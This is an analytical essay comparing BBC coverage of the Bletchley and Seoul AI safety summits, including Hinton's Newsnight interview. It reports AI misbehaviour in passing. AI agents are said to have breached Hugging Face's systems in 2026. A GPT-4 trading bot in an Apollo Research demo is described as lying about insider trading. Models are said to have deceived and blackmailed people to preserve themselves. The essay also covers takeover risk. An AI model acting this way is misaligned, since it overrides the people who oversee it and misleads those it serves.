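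In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The breach cast doubt on the earlier reassurance about loss of control. By then Bengio co-chaired a UN scientific panel of 40 experts, which published a brief on the breach in September. According to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), he said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together in a real system.

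The UN panel defined loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. A single system could meet that definition, whereas the interim report had described a failure of society as a whole. The breach therefore does not show that the 2024 experts were wrong about the models of their time. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI would stay controllable. Two days later, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio called the danger an "unprecedented threat" and urged the council to act.

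## The BBC's interviewees and its tone compared with Bletchley

Searches have found no BBC interview from May 2024 with Bengio, who chaired the interim report, with Michelle Donelan in Seoul, or with an executive from any of the sixteen companies. Donelan did give interviews in Seoul. She told the news agency PA that an AI law had to come "at the right time" and must not be out of date by the time it was published. The Independent carried her remarks.

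Four people are known to have given the BBC their views on AI risk around the time of the summit, and none of them spoke for a government or an AI company. Geoffrey Hinton appeared on Newsnight. The other three appear in *Scarlett Johansson's AI row has echoes of Silicon Valley's bad old days* (2024), the only known BBC article that covers the summit itself. Searches for summit coverage easily miss it because its headline is about a film star.

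| Person | Role | Where and when | Main claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Computer scientist, formerly at Google | Newsnight, about 17 May 2024 | AI will take many jobs and may later try to take control |
| Andrew Strait | Associate director, Ada Lovelace Institute | BBC InDepth, by 23 May 2024 | Voluntary agreements let firms mark "their own homework" |
| Wendy Hall | Professor and computer scientist | BBC InDepth, by 23 May 2024 | Nobody can be sure that companies are keeping their pledges |
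| Rumman Chowdhury | AI ethics expert | BBC InDepth, by 23 May 2024 (paraphrased, perhaps from an earlier interview) | Lost jobs and biased systems are the real problems |

InDepth was a new BBC label for analysis. The article has no byline, but the page offers a recording read by "Zoe", presumably Zoe Kleinman, the BBC's technology editor. The Fijian broadcaster FBC republished the BBC text at 3:47 pm on 23 May, before 5 am in London, so the original must have appeared within about a day of the ministers' meeting.

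### Hinton's interview

Newsnight posted its interview with Hinton on X on 17 May, judging by the post's ID number. That was four days before the leaders met and the same day the interim report came out. Hinton discussed some of the same dangers, but it was not a summit interview, since nothing in the published text connects it with Seoul.

Hinton began by arguing that AI would take over "lots of mundane jobs" and make the economy more productive, which would be welcome if everyone shared the extra wealth. But he expected the wealth to go to the rich instead of the people who had lost their jobs. He proposed a universal basic income, a fixed payment to every citizen, and said he had recommended it when "people in Downing Street" consulted him. Islam does not report whom Hinton advised or when.

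The blogger polymathmind, in *'Pipe Dreams' … the future of work*, quotes parts of the broadcast that Islam left out. Hinton thought a wider gap between rich and poor would improve the chances of right-wing populists. He also said that a basic income would keep people fed and housed but was not enough, because many people get their self-respect from their jobs. Asked which work was safe, he suggested plumbing, because AI was still bad at handling physical objects. By leaving out the remark about self-respect, Islam made Hinton seem a more straightforward advocate of basic income than he had on Newsnight.

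Hinton described the AI of the time as "a not very good expert at almost everything", but he thought it was only a matter of time before AI exceeded human intelligence. He guessed there was a 50% chance that, between five and twenty years from then, people would have to confront AI "trying to take over". This estimate doesn't cover whether the attempt would succeed, though he called the result an "extinction-level threat".

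He said the danger could arise in two ways. AI systems might evolve a motivation to make more copies of themselves, or they might adopt control as a sub-goal, something a system pursues because it helps with another aim. He added that some language models already chose to deceive. Islam's article includes replies from critics of basic income and a government spokesman, but nobody in it disputes the takeover forecast. The interim report had just documented how much experts disagreed about loss of control, and a sentence about that disagreement would have helped readers more than the spokesman's denial did.

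Much of the rest of the interview concerned war. In The Namibian's copy of the article, Hinton describes the use of AI to generate thousands of military targets as the "thin end of the wedge". He was most worried about systems that could decide to kill people without human involvement. He would have preferred a ban on military AI. He thought the world might need something like the Geneva Conventions, but expected governments to agree on this only after "very nasty things" had happened. He foresaw a race in the meantime, and believed the West was well ahead of Russia and slightly ahead of China, which was putting in more resources.

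Hinton's remarks on regulation were his most relevant to the summit. According to polymathmind, he was glad that a discussion had started but said that most regulations had no teeth and that competition between countries and between companies would push development too fast. The following week, sixteen companies signed commitments that carried no penalties.

### The summit in the Johansson article

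The BBC opens its InDepth article with OpenAI's dispute with Johansson and the old Silicon Valley motto "move fast and break things", then asks whether anyone can hold AI companies to their promises, citing the Seoul summit as evidence. It reported that companies had committed to "shelving a product" that did not meet certain safety thresholds, and that these would not be set until the next gathering, in 2025, although a few companies had already published theirs. The BBC's description is plainer and more accurate than the "kill switch" of some American headlines. The article leaves out that each company would choose its own thresholds, but Strait's remark about homework gives readers a fair idea of the problem.

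A more serious flaw is that the BBC called the interim report "a draft UK government report from a group of 30 independent experts", which understated the number of experts and overstated the government's part in their work. Readers could easily have taken the findings for the British government's own view of AI at a time when it was co-hosting a summit on the subject. The article does not name Bengio.

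The BBC conveyed the findings reasonably well. It reported that there was "no evidence yet" that AI could produce a biological weapon or carry out a sophisticated cyber attack, and that the experts found loss of control "highly contentious". It also reported that developers could not fully explain their systems' output and that red-teaming had no best-practice guidelines.

The BBC also made smaller errors. It wrote that a group of "tech bosses" had signed a voluntary pledge at Bletchley, but it was governments that signed the declaration there. It also dated Jan Leike's departure from OpenAI to the week of the summit, although he had given his reasons for leaving the Friday before.

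The article is strongest on the absence of independent checks. The AI Safety Institute declined to tell the BBC whether it had been able to test new products from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft before their release. Hall asked why AI companies should not answer for their claims as drug companies do. She did not oppose the summits, though. She wanted legal regulation "over time" and thought governments were beginning to support it, but warned against rushing and against rules that protected only the West and China.

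### The BBC at Bletchley

There are more traces of BBC coverage from Bletchley. Nine items can be identified from late October and early November 2023. This count treats an interview that ran in several news bulletins as one item and excludes the undated Donelan interview with Nick Robinson.

The earliest dated item is a 26 October episode of Newscast, listed in the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *BBC Newscast* (2023) as "AI: Nothing to 'Lose Sleep Over'?" The presenters, Adam Fleming and Alex Forsyth, discussed the coming summit and the risks and opportunities of AI with the mathematician Hannah Fry and Gina Neff, who ran the Minderoo Centre at Cambridge.

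Neff was also the main critic in the BBC's 28 October analysis, *Can Rishi Sunak's big summit save us from AI nightmare?* She argued that people were worried about their jobs, their news and their ability to communicate. A researcher from the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy made a similar case on the Six O'Clock News and in Radio 4 bulletins, calling for policies that were not on the summit's agenda. The BBC did broadcast criticism of the summit, though much of what survives came from that one Cambridge centre.

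Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, also said on Today that the summit was a "worthwhile endeavour". The Independent reported that he wanted governments to regulate particular uses of AI instead of micromanaging the technology, and feared that speculation would crowd out "proximate challenges" such as the coming elections.

The BBC's *AI bot capable of insider trading and lying, say researchers*, reported from the Bletchley summit, described a demonstration in which a trading bot built on GPT-4 used a made-up inside tip and then denied doing so. It also included reassurance from Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, the safety organisation behind the experiment, who said his team had needed to look for such behaviour and that the model was not plotting. On 1 November the World Service supplied a segment to an American business programme, listed as Marketplace's *Can the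 U.K. summit deliver on AI safety?* (2023). The BBC also ran a headline that day about the summit bringing Elon Musk and world leaders to Bletchley Park.

Musk's conversation with Sunak in London on 2 November produced two more BBC items. Kleinman and Sean Seddon wrote the online report, headlined "Elon Musk tells Rishi Sunak AI will put an end to work". Kleinman then described the event on Newscast in the BBC's *In the room with Sunak and Musk* (2023), a 33-minute episode that also covered new evidence in the Stephen Lawrence murder case. The show notes, like the headline, lead on Musk's prediction that all jobs would eventually be redundant. Euronews' *Elon Musk and Rishi Sunak discuss 'disruptive force' of AI* (2023) emphasised a different remark, that governments had a role "when the public safety is at risk". Six months later the BBC again led with jobs, although Hinton had also talked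 about extinction. A forecast about work affects most readers directly and needs less explaining than one about machines seeking control.

### Quieter, and sceptical about different things

The counts of nine items for Bletchley and one for Seoul are incomplete, so they don't establish that coverage fell sharply. A Cambridge research centre recorded its own BBC appearances before Bletchley, but no similar record is known for Seoul. The online analyses from before Bletchley and after Seoul can be compared more closely, because both survive in full and both assess a summit for a general audience.

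| Criterion | Bletchley analysis, 28 October 2023 | Seoul analysis, by 23 May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Prominence of the summit | Subject of the whole article | A few paragraphs in the middle |
| Headline | Sunak, his "big summit" and an "AI nightmare" | Johansson and Silicon Valley's "bad old days" |
| First voice | Sunak, urging people "not to lose sleep" | Mark Zuckerberg's old motto; Strait is the first interviewee quoted directly |
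| Other voices | A company boss, a critic and Bengio | Hall, Chowdhury and a post by Leike |
| Harms | Bioterrorism, cyber attacks, AI controlling itself, abusive deepfakes, energy use, jobs, bias | Imitation of performers, jobs, bias, biological weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control |
| Main doubts | Whether leaders would come and whether the agenda was right | Whether companies would keep their word and who would check |

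The summit was clearly less prominent in the second article. It is harder to show that the BBC had also become more sceptical, because its Bletchley analysis was already irreverent. The BBC wondered whether the "world's top brass" would travel to a leafy corner of England in the cold, and wrote that Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI, "gushed" about the opportunity. It joked that a signed "Bletchley Park Agreement" would have to wait for the film version. Governments signed the Bletchley Declaration a few days later, though it was far from an agreement that would save the world. The titles of the Newscast episode, the analysis and the World Service segment were all questions, although Marketplace may have written the segment's title.

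Before Bletchley, the BBC was sceptical about the choice of subject, whereas after Seoul it was sceptical about the promises. It had cited a study before Bletchley suggesting that AI's computing infrastructure could use as much energy as the Netherlands within four years, and noted that the summit would not discuss this. The shift is partly due to timing, because only an article written after a meeting can examine what people agreed.

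The BBC also gave Seoul little credit for answering the earlier criticism. Ministers there held a session that covered energy, jobs and bias, as Bletchley's critics had wanted, but the InDepth article does not mention it. The article reports that the word "safety" had been dropped from the conference's title, then turns to people who thought everyday harms were more urgent. It leaves readers unsure whether the new title was a retreat or an improvement. The same passage describes the risks discussed at Bletchley as "the stuff of nightmares", which it attributes to the tech bosses. But the BBC had used "nightmare" in its own headline in October, and the frightening list of threats had come from the British government.

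The mix of voices changed more clearly. The BBC's Bletchley coverage features Sunak, Musk, Clegg and Mostaque, but no minister or company executive speaks in person in the Seoul article. OpenAI appears only through its denial that it meant to imitate Johansson and its statement that it had a ten-point safety process. This made the article more critical in effect, but one article is not enough to show that the BBC had a policy of leaving officials out.

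The events explain much of the drop in prominence. Bletchley was in England and featured Elon Musk in conversation with the prime minister. Kleinman could tell Newscast what it was like to be in the room. The leaders at Seoul met by video link, so reporters could not give a similar account. CSIS noted that news coverage in general was slightly down, so a drop at the BBC needs no special explanation.

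The BBC does not seem to have lost interest in AI either. Within about a week, even with an election on the way, it interviewed Hinton, reported Johansson's complaint and analysed the companies' promises. Its most notable editorial choice was to approach the summit through Johansson. This made sense for general readers, who could see at once what it meant for a company to go ahead after someone had refused. But it also put the BBC's most substantial known account of the Seoul summit under a headline about a celebrity, where it was easy to miss.

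### How the BBC presented Bengio

That article does not name Bengio, which fits a longer pattern. In a May 2023 interview, which survives as Saudi Gazette's *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio feels 'lost' over life's work* (2023), the BBC presented him as a pioneer with regrets who would have put safety before usefulness had he known how fast AI would develop. The Bletchley analysis again called him one of AI's three "Godfathers" and quoted his proposal to license frontier models and revoke the licence of any that proved unsafe. He made that proposal at a Chatham House event, probably the panel on which he and Kleinman both sat, not in a BBC interview.

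By June 2025 Bengio had chaired both the interim report and the full one. James Copnall of Newsday then interviewed him for an episode of the World Service programme The Interview. The programme notice, the BBC's *Yoshua Bengio* (2025), describes him as a "godfather", a Montreal professor, the founder of a research institute and a winner of the Turing Award. It does not mention the international reports or the summits that received them, though Copnall may have raised them on air. The notice concentrates on Bengio's own argument that models which imitate people also pick up human flaws, that some had deceived and even blackmailed people in experiments to preserve themselves, and that developers should build AI that understands humans without copying them.
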